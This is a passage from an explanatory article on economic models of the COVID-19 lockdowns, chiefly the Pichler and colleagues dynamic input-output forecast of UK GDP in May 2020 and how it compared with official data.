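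The Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, cites Brinca and colleagues and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues as finding larger supply than demand effects in most US sectors. It contrasts them with research that emphasizes demand, including a study in which Swedish households cut their spending almost as much as Danish ones, even though Sweden's restrictions were much looser. The two US results agree less on individual sectors than overall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues predicted that falling demand would limit transport and that closures would limit most of manufacturing. Brinca and colleagues found that demand mattered more than average in manufacturing but not in transport.

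The two studies' totals aren't comparable either, because the prediction counts only the larger of an industry's two shocks, while Brinca and colleagues add the two contributions. They also study the labor market, where a fall in productivity counts as a demand shock because it reduces employers' demand for workers. In the market for goods, it would count as a supply shock.

### Jobs, pay and GDP

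Official totals allow a more direct check of the prediction, without any model of supply and demand. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Rates During the COVID-19* (2021) reports that payrolls lost 22.1 million jobs between January and April 2020, falling to 86% of their earlier level. The household survey, which includes the self-employed, shows a 16% fall in employment from February to April. If the unusually large group of "employed but absent" workers had been counted as unemployed, the number of unemployed would have been about 7.5 million higher and the fall in employment about 21%.

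The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020) reports that GDP fell at an annual rate of 31.4% in the second quarter. This is how much GDP would shrink if it kept falling at the same pace for four quarters. The fall in the quarter itself was 9.0%, which would leave about 68.6% of GDP if repeated for four quarters. Together with the smaller fall in the first quarter, this left GDP about 10% below its level at the end of 2019.

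| | Predicted, April 2020 preprint | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, payroll survey | −24% | −14% |
| Jobs, household survey | −24% | −16% |
| Jobs, household survey with unusual absences | −24% | about −21% |
| Wages, private payrolls | −17% | −12% |
| GDP, end of 2019 to second quarter | −22% | −10% |

The predicted 24% loss of jobs was really a loss of work, so the fairest comparison is the 21% figure that includes absent workers. The two look close, but the 21% also includes knock-on losses, so the first-order loss was probably smaller.

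The GDP prediction was further off, and only part of the error comes from comparing a rate at one moment with a quarterly average. Employment in the household survey was 21.0 million lower in the second quarter than at the end of 2019, a fall of about 13%, compared with 16% in April alone. If GDP had fallen 22% at its lowest point and then recovered as employment did, its quarterly loss would have been about 18%, still far more than the actual 10%.

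Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had described their figures as an approximate lower bound on the first-order shocks. A steel plant makes no steel if its steelworkers are at home, but their method counts the work its accountants can still do as continued output. This makes the estimate too low, but other errors evidently made it too high by a larger amount, because the recorded total loss was smaller than the predicted first-order loss even though knock-on effects should have added to it.

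The next table helps locate those errors by comparing each industry's predicted shock with the jobs it lost in April, as a share of its 2018 employment. The job losses come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Highlights* (2020).

| Industry | Predicted shock | Jobs lost in April |
|---|---|---|
| Film and sound recording | −51% | −51% |
| Personal and laundry services | −52% | −53% |
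| Restaurants and bars | −80% | −47% |
| Hotels and other accommodation | −80% | −41% |
| Air transport | −67% | −28% |
| Vehicle and aircraft manufacturing | −58% | −25% |
| Fabricated metal products | −59% | −8% |
| Trucking | −68% | −6% |
| Warehousing | −67% | −6% |
| Real estate | −53% | −6% |
| Outpatient health care | 0% | −16% |

Employment is an imperfect measure of output because firms may keep paying idle staff, as an airline can when it grounds most of its planes. This could explain much of the gap in air transport and some of the gap in restaurants and hotels, but it doesn't explain the gap in trucking and warehousing well, because those industries had goods to move.

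In trucking, the essential score and the demand figure each implied a loss of nearly 70%, and both were wrong. The error in metal products most likely came from Italy's list, which classed 88% of the industry as non-essential. New York and Pennsylvania had published their own lists by April, but without the industry codes needed to match them to employment data. Many American factories evidently kept running, since total hours worked in manufacturing fell by only about 15%, even after allowing for a shorter working week.

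Real estate lost few jobs, and its mistaken 53% shock inflated the predicted loss of GDP in particular. This may be why the predicted losses of GDP and jobs were close, when GDP actually fell by less than employment.

The prediction was more accurate about who would lose work. It put the percentage fall in total wages at 71% of the fall in employment, because low-paid workers would be hit hardest. Between February and April, total pay on private payrolls fell by 12% and hours by 16%, a ratio of 73%. Unemployment also rose much more among people without a high school diploma, from 5.7% to 21.2%, than among college graduates, from 1.9% to 8.4%. These figures also suggest that low-paid workers were hit hardest, though they do not test the predicted 42% loss of jobs in the lowest-paid quarter.

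### The demand figures from 2006

Pichler and colleagues compared the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) earlier predictions with early data on consumer spending in 2020. The broad pattern was the same, with huge losses in hospitality, travel and recreation and smaller ones elsewhere. The largest mismatch was in health care, where the CBO had expected demand to rise by 15% but consumption fell.

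The CBO had assumed that hospitals would fill with flu patients, but had not allowed for the routine care that people would postpone. The April job figures show how large that effect was, with dentists' offices alone losing 503,000 jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues left the 15% rise out of their main estimate but still predicted no loss in health care. Health care and social assistance together lost 2.1 million jobs, about 1.5% of all the workers in their data.

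The age of the CBO study does not fully explain the mistake. The preprint's appendix reproduces assumptions that the economist John Muellbauer published in April 2020, with the pandemic well under way, and these include an 18% rise in health care spending. Muellbauer did anticipate the rise in grocery spending that the CBO missed, assuming a 43% increase in spending on food at home. The CBO used a single figure for all of retail, a 10% fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that British supermarkets were trying to hire tens of thousands of people, but kept the 10% figure.

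No single figure could have fitted all of retail, because different kinds of stores moved in opposite directions. In April, clothing stores lost 740,000 jobs while warehouse clubs and supercenters gained 93,000. Brinca and colleagues also found a positive demand shock for food and beverage stores in March, when people were replacing restaurant meals with groceries.

### Who worked at home

The total number of people who worked at home is a weak test of a telework index. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that 44% of US work could be done remotely, made up of 29% in essential industries and 15% in non-essential ones. People in essential industries were allowed to keep going to their workplaces. If all of them did, only 15% of the workforce would be at home, and if everyone who could work remotely did so, 44% would be. Any survey result between the two would be compatible with the index,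 and job losses would lower the range.

The preprint cites a survey by Zhang and colleagues of Chinese citizens in late February 2020, in which 38% worked from home, 27% went to the office and 25% had stopped working. The 38% is close to both American indices, but it describes what people did in a country with different jobs and rules.

Questions about tasks make a better test. In late March, Adams-Prassl and colleagues asked workers in the United States and Britain what share of their tasks they could do from home. The average share ranged from around 20% to 70% across occupations and was higher in better-paid work. The Remote Labor Index also rises with pay, with a correlation of 0.42 with an occupation's median wage, but its scores are more extreme. Credit analysts and tax preparers score 100%, and 44 occupations, including truck mechanics and locksmiths, score zero.

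Some of this difference may come from how finely each study divides occupations, since averaging over broad groups makes values less extreme. The rest probably comes from the yes-or-no ratings. A mechanic can order parts or write up a repair at home, but the index is zero if the database lists only hands-on activities for that job. Conversely, a tax preparer may need to meet clients or handle paper records even if every listed activity is possible at home.

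## Turning industry shocks into a GDP forecast: the United Kingdom in May 2020

In early March 2020 Honda cut car production in Japan because parts had stopped arriving from China. Inoue and Todo's *The propagation of economic impacts through supply chains* uses the case to show how the lockdown of Wuhan, a center of the car industry, reduced output far outside the city. A table of first-order shocks would have shown no loss at Honda's Japanese plants, because the lockdown did not keep their workers at home.

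A GDP forecast has to include such knock-on losses and follow them through time, since a factory with a month of parts in stock can keep running for a month after its suppliers close. In *Production networks and epidemic spreading*, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2020) tried to do both for the United Kingdom. They adapted the first-order shocks that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had estimated for the United States to 55 British industries, then fed them into a dynamic input-output model, which recalculates every industry's output day by day. The supply shocks averaged about 16% of output, weighted by industry size. In the simulation, output was 26% below normal after two months of lockdown.

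### A model from disaster research

Most economic models assume an equilibrium, in which prices adjust until buyers want exactly what sellers offer. Researchers who study natural disasters often drop that assumption, because shortages after a disaster can last for weeks. In their models, firms follow simple rules for ordering and producing, and some orders go unfilled.

Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model*, say they built on several such models. The economist Stéphane Hallegatte built one in 2008 to estimate the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the 2022 model takes its rule for how firms reorder inputs from his later work with Fanny Henriet and Lionel Tabourier. Others had already applied related models to epidemics. *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia*,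 written before COVID-19, extends a disaster model to industries that lose part of their workforce.

Pichler and colleagues argued that simple rules suited the pandemic because it struck too suddenly for people's expectations to settle. They added a labor force that firms can hire and fire, consumers who avoid infection, and a new production function. They kept prices constant, arguing that prices changed little during the lockdown. The drawback is that a scarce part never becomes more expensive in the model, so it doesn't go to the firms that need it most.

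### One simulated day

Each industry behaves like a single large firm. For example, an imaginary steel industry might normally make £10 million of steel a day with 1,000 workers. It uses 30 pence of ore for every £1 of steel and aims to hold £60 million of ore, enough for 20 days.

The industry begins the day by hiring or firing, depending on how yesterday went. It then orders each of its inputs:

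order = A × D₋₁ + (T − S) / τ

Here A is the amount of the input needed per pound of output, taken from the input-output table, and D₋₁ is yesterday's total demand for the industry's product. T is the industry's target stock of the input, and S is its current stock. τ (tau) sets how many days it takes to close most of the gap between them, and Pichler and colleagues set it to 10. If yesterday's demand was £8 million and the ore stock has fallen to £50 million, the industry orders £2.4 million of ore for production and £1 million for restocking.

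Today's demand, D, is the sum of orders from other industries, households, the government, investors and foreign customers. Household spending moves slowly toward a level that depends equally on current income and expected long-run income. The government in the model replaces 80% of lost wages, as the British furlough scheme did. Households also spend less on restaurants and travel for fear of infection. They save half of that money and spend the rest on safer things.

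Next, the industry finds out how much it can make. Its labor capacity is

C = X₀ × L / L₀

where X₀ and L₀ are normal output and normal employment, and L is employment today. During the lockdown L can't exceed (1 − s) × L₀, where s is the industry's supply shock. With a shock of 40%, steel has at most 600 workers and can make at most £6 million a day.

The input limit, I, is the output that current stocks would allow. For a single input this is S / A, so £50 million of ore is enough for about £167 million of steel, far more than the industry could make in a day. Stocks therefore hide a shortage until they are nearly gone. Actual output, X, is the smallest of the three limits:

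X = min(C, I, D)

For steel this is the smallest of £6 million, £167 million and £8 million, so it makes £6 million. That is only 75% of what customers ordered, and the model gives every customer 75% of its order, whether the customer is a hospital builder or an exporter. The general rule is

delivery = order × X / D

After production, the industry updates its stock of each input:

S₊₁ = max(S + R − A × X, 0)

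S₊₁ is tomorrow's stock and R is the amount received today. If the mines deliver only half of the £3.4 million of ore ordered, the steel industry receives £1.7 million and uses £1.8 million, so its stock falls to £49.9 million. Pichler and colleagues print this equation with a minimum instead of a maximum, but that would keep every stock at or below zero, so it must be a misprint.

The industry also works out how far its workforce is from what it needs:

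ΔL = (L₀ / X₀) × (min(I, D) − C)

ΔL is positive when an industry has too few workers and negative when it has too many. Each day the industry hires one-thirtieth of the workers it lacks, up to the lockdown limit, or lays off one-fifteenth of those it doesn't need. The steel industry needs 200 more workers but can't hire them until the lockdown ends. If demand had been only £4 million, it would have had 200 too many and would have laid off about 13 that day. Laid-off workers have less to spend, which lowers demand the next day.

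GDP on any day is the sum of wages, profits and the rest of value added across all industries. The forecast for a quarter is the average of daily GDP over that quarter.

The ordering rule ties a firm's orders closely to its own sales, which may exaggerate how fast losses reach suppliers. Alleman, Schoors and Baetens (2023) fitted the model to Belgian data in *Validating a dynamic input-output model for the propagation of supply and demand*, and it overestimated the fall in orders between businesses. They thought the model failed to capture firms' reasons for continuing to trade with each other during the crisis.

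### Which inputs an industry cannot do without

With more than one input, the input limit depends on the production function. Under the Leontief function, I is the smallest value of S / A among all inputs, so the industry stops when any one of them runs out, including canteen meals. At the other extreme is a linear function, in which any input can replace any other:

I = (sum of S over all inputs) / (sum of A over all inputs)

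A steel mill with no ore could then keep running if it had enough electricity and catering. Missing workers still reduce output, because labor is modeled separately.

Pichler and colleagues wanted a production function in which a steel mill stops without iron but keeps running without restaurants. They applied the Leontief rule only to critical inputs and assumed that running out of any other input does not affect output. In 2022 they named this the partially binding Leontief function.

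At the forecasters' request, the research company IHS Markit surveyed its industry analysts to find out which inputs are critical. Thirty analysts judged whether each industry could keep producing for two months without a given input. They rated an input 1 if it was critical, 0.5 if it was important and 0 if the industry could do without it. They saw how much the industry spent on each input and assumed that the industry held no stocks.

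Pichler and colleagues reported that analysts gave 477 ratings of "critical", 365 of "important" and 2,338 of "non-critical". A strict Leontief model therefore treats many inputs as indispensable even though the analysts thought firms could do without them. Electricity and gas were critical to more than half of all industries, while hotels and restaurants were critical to five. Makers of basic metals, including steel, had 12 critical inputs out of 55.

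Only one analyst rated each industry in the survey, except for mining and basic metals, which had three. Nobody had tested the ratings against real shortages. The ratings also apply only to a two-month shortage, which is one reason the team did not run its forecast past the end of June.

The choice of function matters a great deal even in a tiny economy. Suppose that each day mines produce £40 of ore, £20 for steel companies and £20 for export. Restaurants produce £85 of meals, £5 for steel companies and £80 for households. Steel companies use their ore and meals to make £100 of steel, all for final customers. GDP is the value of final sales, which is £200 (£20 of ore, £80 of meals and £100 of steel). For simplicity, nobody holds stocks and households don't cut their spending.

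In one crisis, a lockdown stops 80% of restaurant output, and in another, half the miners stay at home. "Half-critical" in the table means that meals count as an important input, and losing all of an important input halves output.

| | Leontief | Half-critical meals | Non-critical meals | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants lose 80%: steel output, share of normal | 20% | 60% | 100% | 84% |
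| Restaurants lose 80%: fall in GDP | 72% | 52% | 32% | 40% |
| Mines lose 50%: steel output, share of normal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Mines lose 50%: fall in GDP | 30% | 30% | 30% | 25% |

When restaurants close, steel companies receive one-fifth of their usual meals. Under the Leontief assumption, they make one-fifth of their usual steel and need much less ore, so the mines lose business too, and GDP falls by 72%. If meals are treated as non-critical, the steel companies run normally and GDP falls by 32%. This is slightly less than the restaurants' own loss of 34% of GDP, because the steel companies save £4 a day on meals and the model counts the saving as profit. Pichler and colleagues acknowledged this and thought the error was small over a few months.

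When ore is short, the Leontief and critical-input functions give the same loss, because steel needs ore in both. The linear function gives a smaller loss, because it lets meals replace some of the missing ore. A survey of critical inputs therefore matters most when a crisis, such as a lockdown, hits industries like restaurants, which sell a little to almost every industry but are essential to few.

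The full UK model showed the same contrast. With the Leontief function, output fell by roughly 70% if the lockdown continued for six months. Output fell least with the linear function, and the critical-input version gave a result closer to the linear one than to the Leontief one.

It was less clear how to treat the ratings of 0.5. The team counted them as non-critical in the May forecast because this fitted early data somewhat better. Alleman and colleagues later used 115 Belgian time series to confirm that the survey made the model more accurate than a strict Leontief model, but they still found it hard to distinguish between the different treatments.

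The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function was a more standard option. It uses one elasticity for a whole group of inputs and can nest groups, so that iron and energy don't replace each other but two kinds of consultant do. Pichler and colleagues objected that nobody had the data to set so many elasticities, and that most models therefore used one or a few for all industries. In the 2021 version they showed that a suitably nested CES function gave exactly the same results as their own. The dispute is therefore more about the source of the numbers than the mathematics. For short crises, an analyst's opinion on each input may be better than one guess applied to all of them.

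### Losses that do not add up

The total impact is not a simple sum of the shocks, because industries compete for the same scarce goods. Pichler and colleagues ran the UK model with the supply shocks but without any fall in demand. From about the twelfth day, output was roughly 5% lower than with both kinds of shock, although one would expect a milder recession without the fall in demand.

The cause was the rationing of electronics, whose makers were short of workers and could produce no more in either case. When other customers kept ordering as usual, the information technology industry got a smaller share of the limited supply than it would have if their demand had fallen, so it ran down its stocks and had to cut its own output. For the same reason, reopening only manufacturing could reduce total output under the Leontief function, because the reopened factories competed for inputs that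 closed industries could not supply.

These results probably depend on the assumption that every customer gets the same share of its order. A supplier that served other businesses before households would cause fewer stoppages. The results still show why a forecaster can't multiply the first-order shock by a fixed number.

The industries that the lockdown hit hard at first had only small knock-on losses over the next two months, but many that it had barely touched shrank substantially as their orders fell or their inputs ran short.

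### What went into the forecast, and what came out

The team had to work quickly, and many of its inputs did not describe Britain.

| Input | Country it describes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output table | United Kingdom | 2014 |
| Falls in consumer demand in a severe flu | United States | 2006 |
| Stocks held by each industry | United States | 2019 or earlier |
| Mix of occupations in each industry | United States | 2018 |
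| Ratings of work that people can do at home | United States | April 2020 |
| List of essential industries | Italy | March 2020 |
| Survey of critical inputs | None in particular | Spring 2020 |
| Fall in investment, 5.6% | United States | First quarter of 2020 |
| Fall in foreign demand, 33% | European countries | Spring 2020 |
| Share of lost wages replaced, 80% | United Kingdom | Spring 2020 |

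The figure for foreign demand was the pessimistic end of a World Trade Organization forecast, while the one for investment was a measurement of what had already happened in the United States.

Some outcome data also influenced the choice of production function. The team compared the job losses in its model with unemployment claims in Washington state and Texas up to late April. Weighted by industry size, the correlation across industries was 0.66 for Washington and 0.72 for Texas. The correlation was negative with the Leontief function, and low when important inputs were treated as critical or half-critical. The forecast was still a real prediction of British GDP, but the team had already seen how a similar shock was affecting jobs in two US states.

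In the scenario, the lockdown began on 23 March and all restrictions on workplaces ended on 23 May. Customers returned to restaurants and travel only gradually, and exports and investment stayed low. The resulting forecast, dated 21 May 2020, put second-quarter GDP 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019.

The quarterly loss is smaller than the loss during the lockdown because the lockdown covered only 53 of the quarter's 91 days. In the model, GDP was about 25% below normal after two months of lockdown and about 16% below normal a month after everything reopened. Weighting these two losses by the days in and out of lockdown gives roughly 21%, close to the published figure.

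The paper's main purpose was to compare reopening plans. A month after the lockdown, GDP would be at 74% of normal if nothing reopened and 76% if only manufacturing, construction and a few related industries did. If everything except consumer-facing businesses reopened, it would reach 82%, two points less than with a full reopening. Most of the gain would therefore come without reopening restaurants and shops, where customers might infect each other.

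### What a table of 55 industries hides

The model treats all the firms in an industry as one. Suppose a country has two equally large steelmakers, one selling only to carmakers and the other only to builders. If the first closes and the second runs normally, carmakers get no steel and builders get everything they ordered. An industry-level model would instead show each group losing half its steel.

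*Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* measures how much this matters, using nearly every supply link in Hungary in 2019, about 1.1 million links among 243,399 firms. On average, two firms in the same industry shared only 23.5% of their purchases, when sorted by supplying industry, and 19.3% of their sales.

The researchers used a production function that also separates essential from non-essential inputs to simulate how the measured fall in each firm's employment would spread. Output fell by 11.5% on the network of firms. When they grouped the firms into 86 industries and simulated the same shock, it fell by 9.6%.

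The researchers then created 1,000 artificial shocks that hit different firms but were identical for every industry as a whole. An industry-level model therefore gives the same loss, 9.6%, for all of them. On the network of firms, losses ranged from 10.5% to 15.3% and were largest when the shock hit firms that many others depended on. The industry-level figure was too low by 18.7% on average and by 37% in the worst case.

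Changing the production function did not remove the problem. With a linear function, losses ranged from 9.5% to 10.8% in the firm network, compared with 5.5% in the industry network. In a standard equilibrium model with Cobb-Douglas functions, they ranged from 5.8% to 8.2% in the firm network and were again 5.5% in the industry network.

These differences are between two simulations, not between a forecast and recorded output, and their size may differ in another country or model. If the UK forecast had understated the fall by the same 18.7%, a model of individual firms would have predicted a fall of about 26%, which is further from the recorded 22.1% than the actual forecast was. Either the gap was smaller in Britain, or other errors in the forecast offset it.

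*Input Output Tables as Sufficient Statistics* (2026) is more favorable to coarse data. It concludes that FIGARO, a set of input-output tables covering 46 countries, contains enough information both to forecast normal years and to model how shocks spread in a crisis. It evaluates the tables by the accuracy of forecasts built on them, but a forecast of a national total can be accurate even when the forecasts for individual industries are wrong, because their errors can cancel out. In the Hungarian simulations, the industry errors were large, ranging from an average underestimate of about 60% for electronics makers to an overestimate of 150% for firms providing support services to banks and insurers.

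## How the UK forecast compared with the outcome

In August 2020 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published its first estimate of GDP for April to June. GDP had fallen 20.4% in the quarter, after falling 2.2% in the previous one, which left it 22.1% below its level at the end of 2019. In May, Pichler and colleagues had forecast a fall of 21.5%.

Other forecasts were less accurate. In May, the Bank of England forecast a fall of roughly 30%, and the median forecast of a group of institutions and financial firms was a fall of 16.6%. In 2021 Pichler and colleagues compared the 16.6% with the actual fall of 22.1%, but they clarified in their 2022 version that the median forecast was measured from the first quarter of 2020, not the end of 2019. Including the 2% fall that the ONS had already reported for the first quarter brings the median forecast to about 18.3%.

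| Forecast made in May 2020 | Fall in GDP from end of 2019 | Error against the first official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues | 21.5% | 0.6 points too small |
| Median of outside forecasters | about 18.3% | 3.8 points too small |
| Bank of England | about 30% | about 8 points too large |

The median forecast's error was still about six times the model's. But ranking three forecasts on a single number is weak evidence about their methods, since one would come first even if the methods were equally good.

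### Revisions to the official figure

The ONS warned in August that its estimates for the first half of 2020 were likely to need larger revisions than usual because public health restrictions had made it hard to collect data. The ICAEW, an accountancy body, later quoted revised falls of 2.5% for the first quarter and 19.8% for the second. This is a combined fall of 21.8%, which halves the forecast's error to 0.3 percentage points.

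The ONS also revises past years in the Blue Book, its annual national accounts. According to the ONS, the 2021 and 2022 editions made larger revisions to the pandemic period, while the 2024 edition changed 2020 and 2021 very little. *UK economy recovery post-pandemic stronger than initially estimated* (2025), a news report on Investing.com, says that the next round reduced the fall in GDP for 2020 from 10.3% to 10%. In August 2026 the ONS introduced changes in method covering 1997 to 2024, so the 2020 figures were still open to revision.

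The ranking looks fairly safe because only a large revision would change it. The May forecast remains closer than the median forecast if the true fall was more than 19.9%, and closer than the Bank of England's if it was less than about 26%. Even if the whole 2025 revision applied to the second quarter, it would change that quarter's figure by only about 1.2 points. The exact error of 0.6 points is much less reliable, because a single revision can change the measured outcome by that much.

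Part of the uncertainty comes from how statisticians define output. The ONS measures much of what schools and hospitals produce by counting their activities, so closing schools and canceling operations reduced GDP even though the government kept funding schools and hospitals. Education output fell 34.4% in the quarter, and health and social work output fell 27.2%. If the ONS had valued these services at their cost, it would have recorded a smaller fall in GDP, and the median forecast would have been closer to the recorded figure.

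### Spending, pay and profits

One table in the paper by Pichler and colleagues probably has two numbers swapped. In both the 2021 and 2022 versions, it gives a fall in value added of 21.5% as the data and 22.1% as the model's result, but the text gives them the other way round. The ONS figures agree with the text and match the table's other data entries. For example, private consumption fell 2.9% and then 23.1%, which combine to the 25.3% in the table. If so, the model forecast a slightly smaller fall in value added than actually occurred.

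The same table compares the parts of GDP, using an updated model that the team ran after the event:

| Change from end of 2019 to second quarter of 2020 | Recorded | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Private consumption | −25.3% | −21.3% |
| Investment | −26.3% | −29.7% |
| Government consumption | −17.5% | −14.2% |
| Exports | −23.3% | −27.8% |
| Imports | −30.6% | −23.9% |
| Wages and salaries | −1.1% | −4.3% |
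| Profits | −26.7% | −22.3% |

The model correctly predicted that profits would fall much more than wages, because the furlough scheme protected workers' pay. Its errors for the components of GDP were all larger than its error for GDP as a whole, where some of them cancelled out. Consumption fell by more than the model predicted, while investment and exports fell by less.

The forecast for government consumption was close to the outcome, but probably for the wrong reason. In the model, the government doesn't cut its demand, and schools and hospitals face almost no supply shock. Most of the simulated 14.2% fall must therefore come from orders that suppliers could not fill, whereas in reality schools closed.

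### Thirty reruns

To find out why the forecast had done well, Pichler and colleagues reran the model with all 30 combinations of six supply scenarios and five production functions. They varied these two assumptions because the results were most sensitive to them.

| Supply scenario | What keeps people from working | Average supply shock |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Closures that UK law required | 3% |
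| S2, S3, S4 | The same closures, plus difficulty keeping workers apart, at three strengths | Between S1 and S5 |
| S5 | Italy's list of essential industries, as in the forecast | 17–19% |
| S6 | Lists from Spain, Germany and Italy | 28% |

The average for S5 is 17% if larger industries count for more and 19% if they all count equally.

UK law closed only non-essential shops, hotels and restaurants, and personal and recreational services. Scenarios S2 to S4 add a shock for industries that could legally open but whose staff normally work close together:

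supply shock = (1 − R) × (1 − E × (1 − ι × P / Pmax))

R is the Remote Labor Index, E is the essential score, and P is an index of physical proximity based on O*NET's job descriptions. Pmax is the highest value of P in any industry. The number ι (iota) is the strength of the effect, set at 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7. Suppose a factory is fully essential, 40% of its work can be done at home, and its proximity index is half the maximum. With ι at 0.4, its supply shock is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, whereas the law alone would give zero. The team assumed that firms would gradually adapt, so the extra shock shrinks to zero by 13 May.

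The production functions were the Leontief function, the linear function, and three versions of the critical-input function, which differ in whether "important" inputs count as critical, half-critical or non-critical.

### Two ways to score a forecast

Pichler and colleagues scored each combination in two ways. The sector error measures how far the forecast was from the recorded output of a typical industry, with larger industries counting for more:

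sector error = ⅓ × Σ (over months) Σ (over industries) w × |y − ŷ|

y is an industry's recorded output in a month as a percentage of its level in February, ŷ is the model's forecast of y, and w is the industry's share of total output. The vertical bars mean the sign of the error doesn't matter. The three months are April, May and June.

The aggregate error keeps the sign, so errors in opposite directions cancel out:

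aggregate error = ⅓ × Σ (over months) Σ (over industries) w × (ŷ − y)

It is positive when the forecast was too optimistic. The 2021 paper prints the first formula with an extra division by the number of industries and the second with the opposite sign. Neither printed formula fits the errors that the paper reports, so both are corrected here.

Suppose a country has two industries of equal size. One falls to 60% of normal and the other stays at 100%, but the forecast for each was 80%. The aggregate error is zero, but the error for each industry is 20 percentage points.

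The original UK forecast had an aggregate error of 0.6 points and a sector error of 13.5 points. The aggregate error was much smaller because the industry errors almost entirely canceled out. Of the 13.5 points, about 7 came from industries for which the forecast was too optimistic and about 6.5 from industries for which it was too pessimistic.

The forecast's sector error of 13.5 points is much lower than the error from predicting no change in any industry. That error would have been at least 23.5 points, because recorded output averaged about 23.5% below normal over the three months.

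These are the aggregate errors for some of the combinations:

| Supply scenario | Production function | Aggregate error |
|---|---|---|
| S1, UK law only | Any except Leontief | +8 to +12 |
| S1 to S4 | Leontief | −4 to −6 |
| S5 or S6 | Leontief | about −30 |
| S5, Italy's list | Critical inputs, "important" ones non-critical | +2.5 |
| Original forecast of May 2020 | Critical inputs, "important" ones non-critical | +0.6 |

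The supply scenario usually mattered more than the production function. The exception was the Leontief function, which made output fall by about half in the two most severe scenarios. In the mildest scenario, it came closer to the recorded total than any other function, but probably by accident, because its unrealistic shortages made up for supply shocks that were too small.

Pichler and colleagues concluded that S5 with half-critical inputs gave the best combination of the two errors. Its sector error was 11.8 points. The correlation between its predicted and recorded output across industries, weighted by size, was 0.75, so the predictions account for a little over half of the variation. The team selected this version after seeing the outcome, so the forecast of May 2020 should be judged by its own sector error of 13.5 points.

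### Cars, planes and cement

The updated model's largest errors were in car making and air transport. British car plants produced 7% of their normal output in April, 14% in May and slightly more than 20% over the whole quarter, compared with about 63% for the quarter in the model. No law had closed the plants. Pichler and colleagues suggested that many firms stopped work to protect their staff, and that others could not get foreign parts. The model could not include shortages of foreign parts because it assumes that imports never run short.

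Air transport fell to 3% of normal, compared with about 50% in the model. The model relied on an old Congressional Budget Office flu study, which implied that households would cut their travel spending by 67%, but the actual cut was close to 100%. The model also assumed that other industries would keep buying business flights as long as they were available, because it treated flights as a non-critical input.

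The large errors for vehicle manufacturing and air transport account for only about one of the 11.8 points of overall sector error, because the two industries make up 1.6% and 0.6% of UK output. The rest comes from smaller errors in larger industries.

The team's example of a success is the cement, lime and plaster industry. Construction buys almost half of its output, and cement production recovered when builders returned to work in June. The model showed the same pattern. However, the model also included a separate supply shock of about 50% to the cement industry, which ended in May, so production would have recovered somewhat in the model even if builders had not ordered more.

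Two industries with almost no shocks of their own provide a better test of the supply links. Public administration had a supply shock of 1.1%, and a group of scientific and technical services had one of 3%. Households did not cut their spending on either. Public administration hardly shrank because the government buys nearly all its output, but the scientific and technical services fell to about 75% of normal when other businesses stopped ordering. The model predicted this difference, which could not have been predicted from the first-order shocks alone.

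### Why Italy's list worked better than Britain's rules

The team used Italy's list in May 2020 because it could not obtain a British one. Using the actual UK rules instead made the forecast much worse. With UK closures alone, every production function except Leontief underestimated the recession by 8 to 12 points.

Pichler and colleagues attribute this to the many firms that closed or cut back without being ordered to. UK law allowed building sites to stay open, for example, so construction had no supply shock under S1, while Italy's list implied a shock of about 36%. The ONS reported that construction output fell 35% in the quarter and linked the loss of housebuilding to social distancing measures.

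The 2021 paper's example, car making, fits less well. The forecast supply shock for vehicles was only about 23%, so using Italy's list did not predict the closure of the car plants either.

Scenarios S2 to S4 modelled voluntary closures directly, using how close together people work. S3 and S4 produced totals similar to the median outside forecast, so they were still too mild. Physical closeness was evidently only part of why firms stopped. Some had lost their customers, and a car plant that can't get foreign parts has to close even if its workers can keep their distance.

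Italy's list may therefore have worked because its legal restrictions were too strict, which made up for several things the model left out. That would also explain why it worked less well for the United States, where most factories kept running, which nobody could have known from the list.

### Skill or luck

In 2022 the team attributed the forecast's success to a mixture of the two. It described the lack of a British list as lucky, because a correct one would have made the supply shocks too weak. It said the choice of production function affected the quality of the predictions most, although the supply scenario had usually mattered more in the 2021 reruns. It also wrote that it had strongly expected both the Leontief and the linear function to work badly.

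The reruns give a rough idea of how much luck was involved in the exact figure. Excluding the two extreme cases, the aggregate errors ranged from about −10 to +10 points. If they were spread evenly over that range, a combination picked at random would come within 0.6 points of the outcome about 6% of the time. The analysts' survey can explain why the forecast avoided the extremes, but not why it came so close, since choosing between two reasonable treatments of "important" inputs shifts the result by a couple of points.

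The inputs also contained plain mistakes. Much of the real estate industry's output is imputed rent, the rent that homeowners are treated as paying to themselves, which a lockdown doesn't affect. The team meant to apply the supply shock only to the remaining 31% of the industry, which gives a shock of about 15%, but used 4.7% by mistake. With the right number, the original model would have predicted a fall of 22.1%, exactly the first official figure.

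The exact match after correcting the real estate shock is weak evidence that the model was better than its forecast, because making several corrections together moved the forecast further from the outcome. When the team combined the correct real estate shock with British data on stocks and several other changes, and kept the original production function, the forecast became 2.5 points too mild. The other changes included ending the lockdown on 13 May instead of 23 May and reducing the fall in foreign demand from 33% to 15%, which both make the recession milder, and a larger fall in investment, which makes it worse.

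Pichler and colleagues deliberately chose not to adjust the model's remaining parameters to fit the data. They had only one pandemic to fit, and argued that doing so would almost certainly lead to overfitting, in which a model reproduces the peculiarities of one event and then fails on the next. The data cover 53 industries over three months, but the resulting 159 numbers are not independent tests. Fear of infection, for example, affected restaurants, hotels and trains at the same time, so a parameter that was wrong in general could improve the fit for all three.

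The production function was the one exception, because the team changed how it treated "important" inputs when a different treatment fit the British data better. Alleman and colleagues tested the model on Belgian data, which adds a second country but covers the same pandemic in the same months. A stronger test would be a different kind of disaster, with the parameters fixed in advance.

### A retrodiction for Austria

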